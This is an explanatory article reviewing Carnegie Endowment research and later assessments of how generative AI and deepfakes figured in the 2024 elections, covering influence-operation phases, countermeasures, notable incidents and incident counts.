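# Carnegie Endowment research on generative AI, deepfakes and the 2024 elections

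## Who at Carnegie studied influence operations, and what was feared for 2024?

Between 2023 and early 2025, researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, published papers on covert propaganda and on how generative AI might affect elections. The best known, Jon Bateman and Dean Jackson's *Countering Disinformation Effectively* (2024), said that generative AI "might not be a game changer". Researchers who looked back a year later broadly agreed. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluded that the outsized effects people had predicted for 2024 did not happen. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, also saw no catastrophe in the US election, but thought the data too limited for a firm conclusion.

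Generative AI produces new text, images, audio or video from what it learned in training. A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. A cheapfake is misleading media made without AI, such as a slowed-down video or an old photograph with a new caption.

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads with intent to deceive. Intent complicates this definition because, as Bateman and Jackson point out, a false claim usually passes through a long chain of people, only some of whom know it is false. They kept the term "disinformation" "begrudgingly", partly because policymakers know it, but a growing number of experts have replaced it with terms such as "misinformation", which leaves intent out. An influence operation is an organised effort, often covert, to sway what a target audience thinks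 or does, and it need not involve falsehoods.

### The Endowment and its two projects

The Endowment takes no institutional positions on public policy. Its papers carry a notice that the views are the authors' own, so "Carnegie predicted" is shorthand for what particular people wrote, and those people did not all agree about AI. The Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, which also published on AI and the 2024 elections, is a different organisation, though both go back to the steelmaker Andrew Carnegie.

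Much of the Carnegie Endowment's work on propaganda came out of its Partnership for Countering Influence Operations (PCIO). The project aimed to foster evidence-based policy against threats in the information environment, meaning the people, media and technologies through which a society produces and receives information. Its team included Alicia Wanless, Jon Bateman and Samantha Lai. Bateman had been an intelligence analyst at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. Lai, a research analyst, has since left. Dean Jackson, Bateman's co-author, had managed a guild that PCIO set up for people who investigate influence operations.

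Much of PCIO's work was stocktaking. The Carnegie Endowment's *Partnership for Countering Influence Operations* lists questions such as which policies people had proposed, which networks the platforms had removed, and what effects, if any, influence operations have. To study the last question, PCIO teamed up with Princeton University's Empirical Studies of Conflict Project. They brought together more than 40 researchers from Europe and the Americas, who worked in three groups and produced six studies. An earlier review, which Carnegie commissioned from Princeton in 2021, had found research on how influence operations affect people and societies "limited and scattered". So when PCIO's staff turned to generative AI, they already doubted that anyone could say how well older kinds of propaganda worked.

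Wanless directs PCIO's successor, the Carnegie Endowment's *Information Environment Project*, which builds on PCIO's work but studies whole national information ecosystems rather than only the operations inside them. Wanless and others have argued that research on this scale needs something like CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund jointly. The project convened the workshop behind Lai, Nimmo and colleagues' *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on how to measure AI's effects.

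Technology companies paid for some of this work. PCIO's donors included Microsoft, Facebook, Google, Twitter and WhatsApp, as well as the Government of Canada, the Hewlett and Knight foundations and Craig Newmark Philanthropies. The Information Environment Project lists as its donors Google, Meta (which owns Facebook and WhatsApp), the same three philanthropies and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The money for the January 2024 guide came from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to work on American competitiveness in AI and other technologies.

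Carnegie says it reviews donations under a donor policy, and that donors cannot approve drafts in advance or influence a project's participants, findings or recommendations. These rules are sensible for papers, but they do less to limit platforms' influence through the data they control, which PCIO itself says researchers struggle to obtain. The conclusion "not a game changer" also suits companies that sell generative AI, which may make some readers suspicious. But Bateman and Jackson also criticised the platforms, finding strong evidence that social media algorithms intensify political polarisation and doubting that companies would give up the business model behind them.

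### Ten phases of an online operation

Two PCIO papers from 2023 are useful for thinking about AI, although neither is mainly about it. The first is *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, by Eric Hutchins, an investigator at Meta, and Ben Nimmo, who had co-written Meta's public threat reports and later joined OpenAI. They borrowed the "kill chain" from cybersecurity, a list of the steps an attacker has to take, which defenders use to look for the earliest step they can break. Earlier versions each covered one kind of abuse, such as hacking or fraud. Nimmo and Hutchins wanted a single list for all of them, since a troll farm and a seller of fake sunglasses both need accounts and need to avoid getting caught.

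Their list has ten phases. An operation may skip some of them.

| Phase | Example from Nimmo and Hutchins | Where generative AI could help |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Acquiring assets | Russia's Internet Research Agency, the original troll farm, rents offices in Saint Petersburg | Writing code for websites or malware; no help with offices or SIM cards |
| 2. Disguising assets | Fake accounts with stolen or computer-made profile pictures | Faces, names and life stories for people who do not exist |
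| 3. Gathering information | Tracking the size and activity of American social media groups | Summarising material; designing monitoring tools |
| 4. Coordinating and planning | Anti-vaccine activists train recruits on Telegram | Drafting plans, instructions and internal reports |
| 5. Testing platform defences | Posting variants of a forbidden image to see which survive | Producing the variants |
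| 6. Evading detection | Writing "vaxcin" for the French "vaccin" | Rewording a message so that no two copies match |
| 7. Indiscriminate engagement | The Chinese network Spamouflage posts videos with no attempt to find viewers | More posts for less money |
| 8. Targeted engagement | Advertising, or emailing journalists under a false name | Fluent translation; messages and replies to suit one reader |
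| 9. Compromising assets | Russian military intelligence steals passwords with deceptive emails | More convincing emails |
| 10. Enabling longevity | Reviving a banned persona on a new account | Rebuilding a set of personas quickly |

Nimmo and Hutchins illustrate the chain with a hypothetical network that opens accounts through an obscure email provider (phase 1), gives them AI-made faces (phase 2) and then spams links to state media (phase 7). An investigator who can spot that email provider together with that type of face can remove the next batch of accounts before they post anything. If spammers and spies use the same type of face, a detector for it catches them as well.

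The realistic faces came from generative adversarial networks, an older technique that trains one neural network to make images and a second to distinguish them from real photographs, until the second often mistakes them for real. Investigators first saw influence operations use such pictures on a large scale in December 2019. By April 2022, all four networks of accounts in Meta's latest report on coordinated inauthentic behaviour had them. So covert propagandists were routinely using AI to disguise themselves well before ChatGPT came out.

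In *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), OpenAI described more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that it had disrupted that year. Their operators most often used its models at an intermediate stage, after they had internet access, email addresses and social media accounts but before they put finished posts or malware online. One network had ChatGPT write biographies for its fake accounts, and others had it write comments and long articles. People still did much of the work, and according to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*, none of the operations in the first batch OpenAI reported relied on AI-made content alone.

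More recent cases include requests for help with office work. In OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026), users who were probably in China asked for comments and political cartoons, but also for help editing work reports and designing systems to monitor social media, tasks that belong to phases 3 and 4. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes another case, in which a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for a plan to discredit Japan's prime minister and ChatGPT refused. OpenAI sees only what people type into its own products, so it would miss an operation that runs a downloadable model on its own computers.

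Nimmo and Hutchins restricted the model to behaviour that an investigator can observe, and they define "engagement" as any attempt to interact with outsiders, successful or not. Spamouflage therefore counts as engaging even though its posts typically drew no response from anyone outside the network. This limits the model's use for studying elections, because an analyst can use it to find where AI saves an operator time, but not whether the operation changed any voter's mind.

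### When an influence operation is malign

The second paper takes up a problem of definition. Yadav, Riedl and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes an Influence Operation Malign?*, define influence operations as organised attempts to affect an audience or an outcome toward a specific aim. That takes in a polio vaccination drive and a billboard for hamburgers. What, then, makes some of them unacceptable in a democracy? The authors, Wanless among them, propose three criteria:

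- Transparency of origin: can the audience see who is behind the message and who pays for it?
- Quality of content: is the information accurate, complete, timely and coherent?
- Call to action: does the operation ask people for something peaceable, or for hatred or violence?

An operation must meet all three criteria. True information from a hidden source does not qualify, and neither does a falsehood that its author openly signs.

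Yadav and colleagues applied the criteria to the US government's campaign for the invasion of Iraq, climate change denial in the United States, and the 2019 election campaign of India's governing party, the BJP. All three failed the criteria, and none needed generative AI. By one estimate, the BJP assigned 900,000 party workers to set up WhatsApp groups, each for a particular kind of voter. The US government hired a British public relations firm for $540 million to run covert propaganda in Iraq, including television segments that looked like the work of Arabic news networks.

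This is a somewhat one-sided test of the criteria, since the paper has no detailed case that passes. The third criterion also makes little difference. The BJP's campaign mostly asked people to vote for the party, which is a peaceful request, and it failed because it hid its origins and used false content. The Iraq case shows how hard intent can be to establish. In the main text, the authors decline to call the false claims about Iraqi weapons disinformation, because it remains unclear whether US officials knew they were untrue, but in their summary of the case they call much of the material "knowingly" false.

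The criteria don't consider how a message was made. A party that uses a chatbot to translate an accurate leaflet and signs the result meets them, and a hidden campaign fails even if people wrote every word. Yadav and colleagues also left out scale, which they thought less relevant to democratic principles, although it was a large part of what worried people about generative AI.

### The warnings before the 2024 elections

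The number of elections in 2024 did much to raise alarm. OpenAI counted elections in 50 countries with more than 2 billion voters. The Carnegie Council, in *Artificial Intelligence and Election Integrity in 2024* (2024), counted about 64 countries, including India, the United States, Indonesia and Mexico, and did not expect voting on that scale again until 2048. ChatGPT had been public for little more than a year when 2024 began.

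In January 2024, experts in the World Economic Forum's annual survey ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, ahead of extreme weather. The category covers all false information, but the Forum named AI as one reason it ranked first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he was worried about models that could persuade and mislead people in one-to-one conversation, with an election due the following year. In October 2024, Carnegie Council fellows still wrote that malevolent uses of AI were "perhaps the biggest threat to democratic governance".

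Researchers had much the same worries. Lai and colleagues reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harms of generative AI to the information environment. In just over a third, the authors feared that it would undermine democratic decision-making. Persuasion, a loss of trust in institutions and easier scaling of influence operations each came up in a little more than a fifth. Looking back, Simon and Altay described the mood as fear of a "misinformation apocalypse".

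Bateman and Jackson noted at the time that AI experts, commentators and politicians were predicting that disinformation would get dramatically worse, while many disinformation researchers were more measured, though some were also worried.

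## What did Carnegie's authors expect generative AI to do to elections?

Carnegie's authors had little evidence to go on, and they reached different conclusions. In *The Consequences of Generative AI for Democracy, Governance and War*, Feldstein (2023) called the technology's potential impact "enormous", but added that speculation about it was based on few hard facts. A few months later, Bateman and Jackson took a calmer view, warning that it was too soon for strong predictions. Their guide is mostly about ways to counter disinformation, but they added a closing chapter on generative AI because the technology had advanced so fast during their research.

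### Why it "might not be a game changer"

Bateman and Jackson first acknowledge the dangers of generative AI, which makes false content fast and cheap to produce. Propagandists no longer need to learn or hire skills such as translation, photo editing or even charisma. Their content can look more realistic than anything they could have made without AI, and they might use personal information to tailor it to a specific audience. They can also use a model to reword existing material, such as a terrorist's manifesto, so that it evades systems built to detect the original.

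Their doubts start with the history of deepfakes. People had worried about deepfakes since 2017, but by January 2024 the technology had had hardly any political impact. Deepfakes did harm as nonconsensual pornography, and fraudsters sometimes used them, but few people had tried to mislead a whole public with one, and those attempts had largely failed. The guide's two main examples, both from Russia's war in Ukraine, are a fake video of Volodymyr Zelenskyy aimed at Ukrainians and a deepfake of Vladimir Putin aimed at Russians. Their makers timed them carefully, and hackers got them onto television news networks, which should have made them more believable. Neither seems to have persuaded many people. Bateman and Jackson suggest this may be because viewers trusted the national authorities who debunked them.

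The two videos are real but limited evidence. Both impersonated a wartime president whose government could reach the whole country with a denial, which a candidate for a town council can't do. The explanation also doesn't fit well with research the guide cites elsewhere, in which Emily Thorson found in 2015 that a false claim can leave people feeling worse about a politician even after an immediate correction.

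Bateman and Jackson also thought that bad actors had little need for deepfakes, since cheapfakes were easier to make and worked well enough. That was a good reason to expect few deepfakes in early 2024, but it holds only while deepfakes are harder to make. Once someone can produce a convincing video by typing a sentence into a phone, a deepfake takes no more effort than a cheapfake such as an old photograph with a new caption.

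Their most important point is that whether people accept a claim, true or false, can often depend less on how realistic it looks than on repetition, an appealing story, the apparent authority of the source, loyalty to a group and the viewer's state of mind. In Hendrix and Jackson's *How to Counter Disinformation Based on Science* (2024), an interview with the guide's two authors, Bateman gave the example of Americans whom mislabelled pictures and misleading text, without any deepfakes, had persuaded that the 2020 election was stolen.

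This step rests on research rather than on a guess about new technology, and I think it is the strongest part of the argument.

Bateman and Jackson answer the worry about realism more directly than the one about volume. Yet their list of things that make people believe a claim includes repetition, and producing content cheaply in volume lets an operator repeat a claim. The list also includes apparent authority, and a cloned voice carries the authority of the person it imitates.

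They are also sceptical about microtargeting, which means using personal data to send personalised content to narrow groups or individuals. Advertisers already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on tailored messages, and the measured effects on politics are small. In a Dutch experiment in 2018, Tom Dobber and colleagues showed people political ads on issues they were likely to care about. The ads made people modestly more likely to vote for the party behind them, but did not make the issue seem more important. Other researchers matched ads to viewers' personalities, as the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had claimed to do. Such ads can improve feelings towards a candidate, but the evidence is mixed on whether they change votes more than ordinary ads do.

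In the interview, Jackson recalled that a carmaker, possibly Hyundai, had used generative AI to upload 60,000 versions of one ad. Jackson doubted that there are 60,000 stable facts about a person that determine which car ad will work, and expected sharply diminishing returns.

Bateman and Jackson doubted that generative AI would produce a breakthrough in persuasion, because big data, applied statistics and earlier kinds of AI had not. They allowed, however, that it might invent forms of microtargeting better than anything humans had come up with. But unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can reply to objections. That kind of persuasion is closer to what Sam Altman had told the Senate about, and experiments published as late as 2026 have tested it directly.

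The studies also mostly tested whether ads change votes. Bateman and Jackson found none that specifically assessed whether microtargeted disinformation keeps people at home, tricks them about voting rules or makes them more distrustful or apathetic. A message with the wrong election date could stop someone from voting without changing their political views. An average can also hide a strong effect on a few people. Bateman and Jackson raise this problem about research on countermeasures but not about research on microtargeting.

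Defenders can use AI too. It might help fact-checkers sort claims and find relevant evidence, or help platforms judge sources faster. By 2024, security products and social media companies had long used machine learning to detect attacks and fake accounts. Bateman and Jackson expected the other benefits only if the tools worked as advertised and people checked the results.

They left the long-term effects open, but thought generative AI might be the latest of what Wanless calls "information disturbances", historical developments that upset the balance of an information ecosystem for a time. In Hendrix and Jackson, Bateman also worried about the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gets from dismissing real evidence as fake because everyone knows that fakes exist. The guide's AI chapter doesn't discuss it. Jackson called generative AI a "booster" for existing problems and expected the bigger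 upheavals outside elections. For instance, if people get answers from a chatbot instead of following links from a search engine, midsize news outlets could lose the advertising revenue they need to survive.

Jackson returned to the subject in Jackson and Conroy's *Apocalypse later?* (2024), a review of AI's role in that year's elections. In a conversation published by Review of Democracy (2025), Jackson and the communication scholar Samuel Woolley discussed how AI could strain or even crack the foundations of democracy.

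### Wilde on what nobody can measure

*The Misguided Emphasis on U.S. Political Campaign Hacks* (Wilde 2024) doesn't discuss AI, but its argument is relevant to AI. In August 2024 Iran had tried to hack the accounts of advisers to the US presidential candidates, and someone had passed stolen Trump campaign emails to reporters. Gavin Wilde, then a nonresident fellow at Carnegie, thought this was regrettable but not worth "catastrophizing".

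Wilde objected that Americans use "election security" to cover both the voting process and public debate, which are very different. Casting and counting votes is a fairly closed process, so officials can map the systems, check who has access, and keep paper ballots for an audit. Public debate is open, with no baseline for what healthy debate looks like and few standards for measuring foreign influence on it. Wilde thought the effect of foreign influence on voters was unclear, "if not wholly unknowable", and expected that even the best security programme would fail to separate it from the effects of domestic politics. Wilde therefore argued that governments should aim to make public debate resilient, since they can't keep foreign influence out altogether.

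Like the emails, a deepfake of a candidate may affect what people think, but it doesn't change the vote count. Wilde's argument supports calm about such things, but it doesn't support the claim that AI has little effect. If the effect is unknowable, nobody can show whether it is small or large.

### Where Csernatoni disagreed

Raluca Csernatoni, a fellow at Carnegie Europe, the Endowment's centre in Brussels, was the most alarmed of these authors and wrote after most of the year's voting was over. *Can Democracy Survive the Disruptive Power of AI?* (Csernatoni, 2024) warned in December that AI-driven disinformation campaigns could tip close elections, influence turnout or manipulate important groups of swing voters. The article mentions fakes from several countries, including false audio of politicians in Britain and Slovakia, but doesn't estimate how many votes any of them changed.

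Csernatoni disagrees most plainly with Bateman and Jackson's guide about how much a fake's realism matters. She describes AI copies of a person's face and voice as "highly persuasive" and expects serious psychological harm as people struggle to tell real from fake. Bateman and Jackson argue that people can fail to spot a fake and still not believe what it shows, because other things matter more to belief.

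Csernatoni sees the speed and quantity of AI output as central to the problem, and notes that people can combine AI tools to automate everything from making a message to spreading it. Csernatoni reports that people had made more than 15 billion images with text-to-image systems since 2022, and were making about 34 million a day. These figures count only production, and most of the images presumably had nothing to do with politics. Bateman and Jackson accept that content will get cheaper, but point out that any message still competes with everything else that influences a person.

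Csernatoni also expects personalisation to work. The article describes "demos scraping", the continuous collection of citizens' digital traces to learn their preferences, and argues that malicious actors could combine it with generative AI to exploit individual weaknesses. The microtargeting studies give reason to doubt this prediction. Csernatoni next cites a finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, that chatbots repeated Russian misinformation. This is worrying, but it doesn't show that tailored propaganda persuades people better.

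Csernatoni's view of trust differs from Bateman and Jackson's mostly in emphasis. Csernatoni fears a gradual process in which synthetic content makes reliable sources harder to find, voters grow cynical about the whole electoral process, and democracies become more open to foreign interference. Bateman and Jackson treat distrust mainly as an existing condition that helps disinformation spread. Both could be right, since people who distrust the news may be easier to confuse, and confusion may make them trust it even less. But a decline over ten years would hardly show up in a study of one election, so neither position is easy to test.

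Much of Csernatoni's article is about interference by foreign authoritarian governments, while Bateman and Jackson consider domestic disinformation far more common and influential than foreign disinformation.

Even so, "not a game changer" and "could tip a close election" don't contradict each other. Suppose a campaign reaches 10 percent of voters and gets 1 percent of those to switch from one candidate to the other. That changes one vote in a thousand and moves the margin by 0.2 percentage points, which would decide a very close election but make no difference in most. Bateman and Jackson would also have little reason to dispute Csernatoni, who accepts that many variables shape how people receive AI-made content and notes that extremist memes work partly by confirming existing biases and giving like-minded people a sense of community.

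### How the guide graded ten countermeasures

If AI mostly adds to an old problem, it matters how well the existing remedies work. Bateman and Jackson's *Key Takeaways From Countering Disinformation Effectively* (2024) evaluates ten of them, which they narrowed down from nearly two dozen proposals after consulting other experts. They left out ideas they could not easily evaluate, such as antitrust action against technology companies. Over more than a year, they reviewed hundreds of papers to assess how much researchers know about each measure, how effective it seems and how easily it scales.

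| Countermeasure | Knowledge | Effectiveness | Ease of scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting local journalism | Modest | Significant | Difficult |
| Media literacy education | Significant | Significant | Difficult |
| Fact-checking | Significant | Modest | Modest |
| Labelling social media content | Modest | Modest | Easy |
| Counter-messaging | Modest | Modest | Difficult |
| Cybersecurity for elections and campaigns | Modest | Modest | Modest |
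| Sanctions, indictments and cyber operations | Modest | Limited | Modest |
| Removing inauthentic networks | Limited | Modest | Modest |
| Limiting data collection and targeted ads | Modest | Limited | Difficult |
| Changing recommendation algorithms | Limited | Significant | Modest |

No measure got the top grade in all three columns. The ones that seem most effective tend to be slow, expensive or untested, and the quicker ones have narrower effects. Media literacy comes closest, but reaching many people takes years and costs a lot.

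The effectiveness grades are partly informed guesses. Changing recommendation algorithms gets the top grade although independent researchers had never directly studied it as a remedy. Local journalism also gets the top grade because towns that lose their newspapers suffer, but nobody had tested whether new funding reverses the damage. In the interview, Jackson called this the "Humpty Dumpty problem". More basically, it is hard to judge how well any of the remedies works without knowing how much harm the disinformation was doing.

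Four of the ten bear most directly on AI:

- Fact-checking is the best-studied measure, with nearly 200 articles reviewed for the guide. It often corrects a specific false belief but rarely changes support for a politician. Checking a claim also takes longer than inventing one, and AI could widen that gap or help to narrow it.
- Labels work best when they are large and blunt. They can also make people too trusting of whatever has no label, which would be a problem if platforms labelled only some AI-made content.
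- Network takedowns are hard to assess because platforms hold most of the data. AI may help operators disguise their accounts, but a handful of studies suggest that such networks don't spread disinformation very effectively anyway.
- Limits on targeted ads score poorly because the ads themselves seem only modestly persuasive. If AI made personalised messages much more powerful, this grade would have to change.

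Because so much is uncertain, Bateman and Jackson advise governments to act like investors with a diversified portfolio. Governments should combine quick measures, such as fact-checking and labels, with long-term bets on local journalism and media literacy, and plan to reassess each policy so they can shift resources as evidence comes in. The advice is sensible but rather general. Bateman and Jackson didn't study how the measures work together, and they give no figures for how much to spend on each.

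### Signatures, watermarks and AI literacy

Csernatoni wanted governments to go further and adopt binding rules that make companies legally and financially accountable for synthetic content. The rules would be intended partly to promote content provenance, or technical records that show where a piece of media came from.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity offers a digital signing system that certifies a file's source and lets viewers check it. Watermarks identify content as machine-made. Csernatoni notes that visible watermarks can spoil an artist's work, that those hidden in a file's metadata are easier to tamper with, and that developers still struggle to make watermarks accurate and robust. Csernatoni expects few companies or individuals to make provenance tools a priority without legislation.

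Bateman and Jackson also object that provenance records only help people who choose to trust them. Many believers in disinformation already reject careful journalism and scientific consensus, and are unlikely to be persuaded by a record from the same institutions. A law could require companies to attach the records, but it couldn't make people value them. Provenance might do more against the liar's dividend, since a politician would find it harder to dismiss a recording as fake if its source could be verified, although a secret recording may well have no such record.

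Csernatoni also called for AI literacy, citing Finland's national programmes and Google's "prebunking" videos, which show viewers common manipulation techniques before they encounter them. Bateman and Jackson also rated media literacy highly, and found that the most successful courses teach people to seek out good information. Csernatoni, too, opposed making ordinary people responsible for spotting deepfakes, which even trained experts find difficult.

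## What did generative AI do in the 2024 elections, and how did observers judge it?

The case that alarmed people most came a few months before 2024. On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with journalist Monika Tódová. The conversation never took place. Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military support for Ukraine, and journalists asked whether this was the first election swung by deepfakes.

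### The main incidents

Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, reconstructed how the clip spread. It appeared at 12:05 p.m. on the Telegram channel of Štefan Harabin, a former head of the Supreme Court, who had forwarded it from a hidden account. Around 3 p.m., Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook, where it reached far more people. The police published a warning about AI fakes an hour later, and the news agency AFP debunked the clip shortly before 10 p.m. Facebook flagged it as false the same day, but Marček's copy was still up in November.

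An AFP fact-checker put the total at more than 100,000 views. Slovakia has about 3.5 million Facebook users, so the clip probably reached a small minority of voters, although it also spread through chain emails, which nobody could count. The clip was crude, with still photographs, poor sound and subtitles.

Exit polls ask people how they have just voted, so Šimečka's lead in them, on which much of the speculation rested, would already reflect any votes the clip had changed. The gap between the exit polls and the result suggests a polling error. A likely cause, which De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) offer in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, is that Fico's distrustful supporters were unwilling to talk to pollsters. They also point to long-standing sympathy for Russia and to a survey in which only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government. More than half already believed stories about election manipulation.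 Many of the people who were ready to believe the clip were probably already inclined to vote for Fico.

De Nadal and Jančárik allow that the clip may have had some effect. They note that it is hard to tell how far a fake spreads on messaging apps, and that well-known politicians gave this one credibility. Nobody has shown that it decided the election or that it had no effect.

In the best-known American case, up to 25,000 New Hampshire voters received a phone call in January 2024 in which an AI copy of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the Democratic primary, according to a Munich Security Conference (2024) analysis by Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler. The deception was quickly exposed, and the Federal Communications Commission fined the man behind it $6 million. It is unknown whether anyone stayed home because of it. To be fooled, voters had to believe that the president was personally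 calling to ask them not to vote. A fake call from an election official saying that a polling station had closed might be more believable.

In Taiwan's election that month, deepfake videos promoted hoaxes such as a "secret history" of the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. Microsoft traced the operation to China and called it the first confirmed case of a state using AI-made material to influence a foreign election. As in New Hampshire, people quickly debunked the fakes.

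India's parties used AI far more, and mostly openly. They used it to translate speeches into languages the candidate didn't speak and to make videos of dead politicians addressing voters. In one widely shared cheapfake (a fake made without AI), an editor cut the word "not" from opposition leader Rahul Gandhi's statement that Prime Minister Narendra Modi would not win.

Two other elections often cited in discussions of AI are not clear examples of its use. Muharrem İnce withdrew from Turkey's presidential race in May 2023, three days before the vote, after alleged sexual images of him circulated online. İnce said they were fabricated and spoke of deepfakes, and reports that AI was involved rest largely on that statement. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election, which the far-right outsider Călin Georgescu had won. The intelligence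 documents that the government released before the ruling mainly described coordinated accounts and paid influencers promoting Georgescu on TikTok. This may well have been an influence operation, but such an operation does not require generative AI.

### When real pictures are called fake

In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had "A.I.'d" a photograph of the crowd at one of her rallies. Thousands of people had been there, and journalists had taken their own pictures. Some of Trump's supporters pointed out that the side of Harris's plane didn't reflect the crowd, but the plane was angled away from it.

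This is close to what the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the liar's dividend, which Bateman had worried about. In a more typical case, a candidate in India claimed that a recording of him criticising his own party was a deepfake, but independent fact-checkers found it authentic. Jackson and Conroy point out that Trump's case differed slightly because he was denying evidence of an opponent's popularity rather than of his own misconduct.

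Calling a real recording fake is unlikely to convince people when it shows a rally with thousands of witnesses. The tactic should work better on a private conversation that only one phone recorded. AFP's fact-checker in Slovakia knew of no affordable and reliable way to detect AI-made audio. Politicians can also do the reverse, sharing a fake and claiming to believe it is real. In Argentina's 2023 election, candidates called authentic videos deepfakes and alleged that deepfakes were real.

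### What the counts include

Several groups tried to count how often AI turned up in elections. Their totals range from 11 to 215, mostly because they counted different things.

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, confirmed 16 viral fakes in the 2024 UK general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. Samuel Stockwell, who led this work, relied on published sources, so the count covers only cases that someone had noticed and written about. Stockwell reported in *No anarchy in the UK* (Open Forum, 2024) that most of the viral fakes in Britain came from members of the public, many of whom said they were joking or trolling.

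Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024), a law firm's summary of the Institute's later report, describes "far higher" but still moderate volumes of viral AI disinformation in the United States. The Institute had three prominent deepfakes tracked. A parody video of Harris peaked after Elon Musk shared it, and the ten most influential accounts that spread it all belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans, with no sign of bots. News outlets helped spread another fake, of a smirking Secret Service agent, by reporting that it was fake. In a separate survey, 48 percent of American respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their vote. People are poor judges of what changed their minds, so this figure is better evidence of their worry about deepfakes than of any effect on their votes.

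In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They asked whether each case was meant to deceive and found that 39 were not. These included parodies, chatbots that gave wrong answers to honest questions, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his own voice. Four of the remaining cases were financial scams, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception.

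Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated that making each deceptive item without AI, for instance by hiring a voice actor or a Photoshop expert, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. A government or a national campaign can easily afford that, which supports their view that AI added little to what such groups could already do. The argument is less convincing for the British pranksters, few of whom would have paid an actor several hundred dollars for a joke. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that the database may be missing many entries, though a German Marshall Fund list that began in September 2023 had only 133.

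The largest count comes from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland. Its *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) lists 215 incidents in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections that year. Four-fifths of the countries had at least one. Candidates and parties produced 25 percent of the incidents and foreign actors 20 percent, while 46 percent had no known source.

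According to a 2025 IPIE press release, the database of 215 incidents covers all reported political uses of generative AI, including voter targeting. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* incorrectly describes them all as deceptive deepfakes. The researchers built the database from media coverage and classed 69 percent of the incidents as having a harmful role. This figure is not directly comparable to Kapoor and Narayanan's even split, because they judged what the maker intended, whereas IPIE recorded how an incident was portrayed. Reporters are also more likely to write about a scandal than about a translated speech.

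Another measure is the share of misleading or viral content that involved AI. Simon and Altay collected figures on this from Meta, the fact-checking company Logically Facts, the News Literacy Project (an American educational non-profit) and researchers in India and Bangladesh.

| What they examined | Share involving AI |
|---|---|
| Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms during the year's elections | Under 1% |
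| 1,695 fact-checks by Logically Facts | 1.35% |
| 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India | About 1% |
| Fact-checked content in Bangladesh (deepfakes only) | 1.9% |
| US election misinformation logged by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |

The five shares agree even though the samples are very different. All of them depend on someone recognising AI, and they count a post with ten viewers the same as one with ten million. Still, AI could have made most of the misleading content in 2024 only if detection had failed on a huge scale. Cheapfakes, false captions and plain false statements were far more common.

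### What foreign operations did with AI

Foreign governments used generative AI, but it gave them few visible successes. In September 2024 US intelligence agencies said it was helping to "improve and accelerate" parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them. A month earlier, Microsoft had observed that nearly all the groups it followed were trying to use AI, but that many had gone back to simple edits, misleading descriptions and fake logos. These groups had access to the new tools and good reason to use them, so their return to old methods is better evidence of AI's limited value to them than a low count of deepfakes.

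A Russian-linked operation known as CopyCop used chatbots to rewrite real news stories to suit Russia's position on Ukraine, partly for British readers. Its operators often forgot to delete their instructions to the chatbot, and most of the articles attracted little attention. However, Russian media influencers spread some of the material to tens of thousands of users.

In the same month as the intelligence agencies' statement, the US Department of Justice seized 32 web domains from another Russian operation, Doppelganger, which imitated outlets such as the *Washington Post* and promoted some of its sites with AI-made advertisements. *Disinformation*, a workshop summary from the British security research centre CREST, describes Americans' direct exposure to influence operations as "tiny". It adds that researchers have hardly studied operations in conflict zones, so this may not be true there.

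### Why the effect seemed so small

By early 2025 most observers agreed that AI had mattered less in the 2024 elections than people had feared. They disagreed about why, and therefore about whether the same would be true of later elections.

Simon and Altay's explanation is mainly about voters. For AI misinformation to have the effect people fear, they argue, AI has to add more misinformation than reliable information, the additional misinformation has to reach people, and it has to persuade them. They accept the first condition for the sake of argument but doubt the other two, because people have limited attention, get most of their political news from a few sources they trust, and already have access to more false stories than they want. The people who read a lot of misinformation tend to look for it, so producing more mostly gives the same readers more to choose from.

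Simon and Altay cite Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's review of 40 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising in American general elections had an average persuasive effect of zero. In a later experiment, a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, but changed turnout only slightly. If professional campaigns with large budgets achieve so little, an online troll using AI-generated images is unlikely to do much better. This evidence is strong for national contests, where most voters already have a view of the parties.

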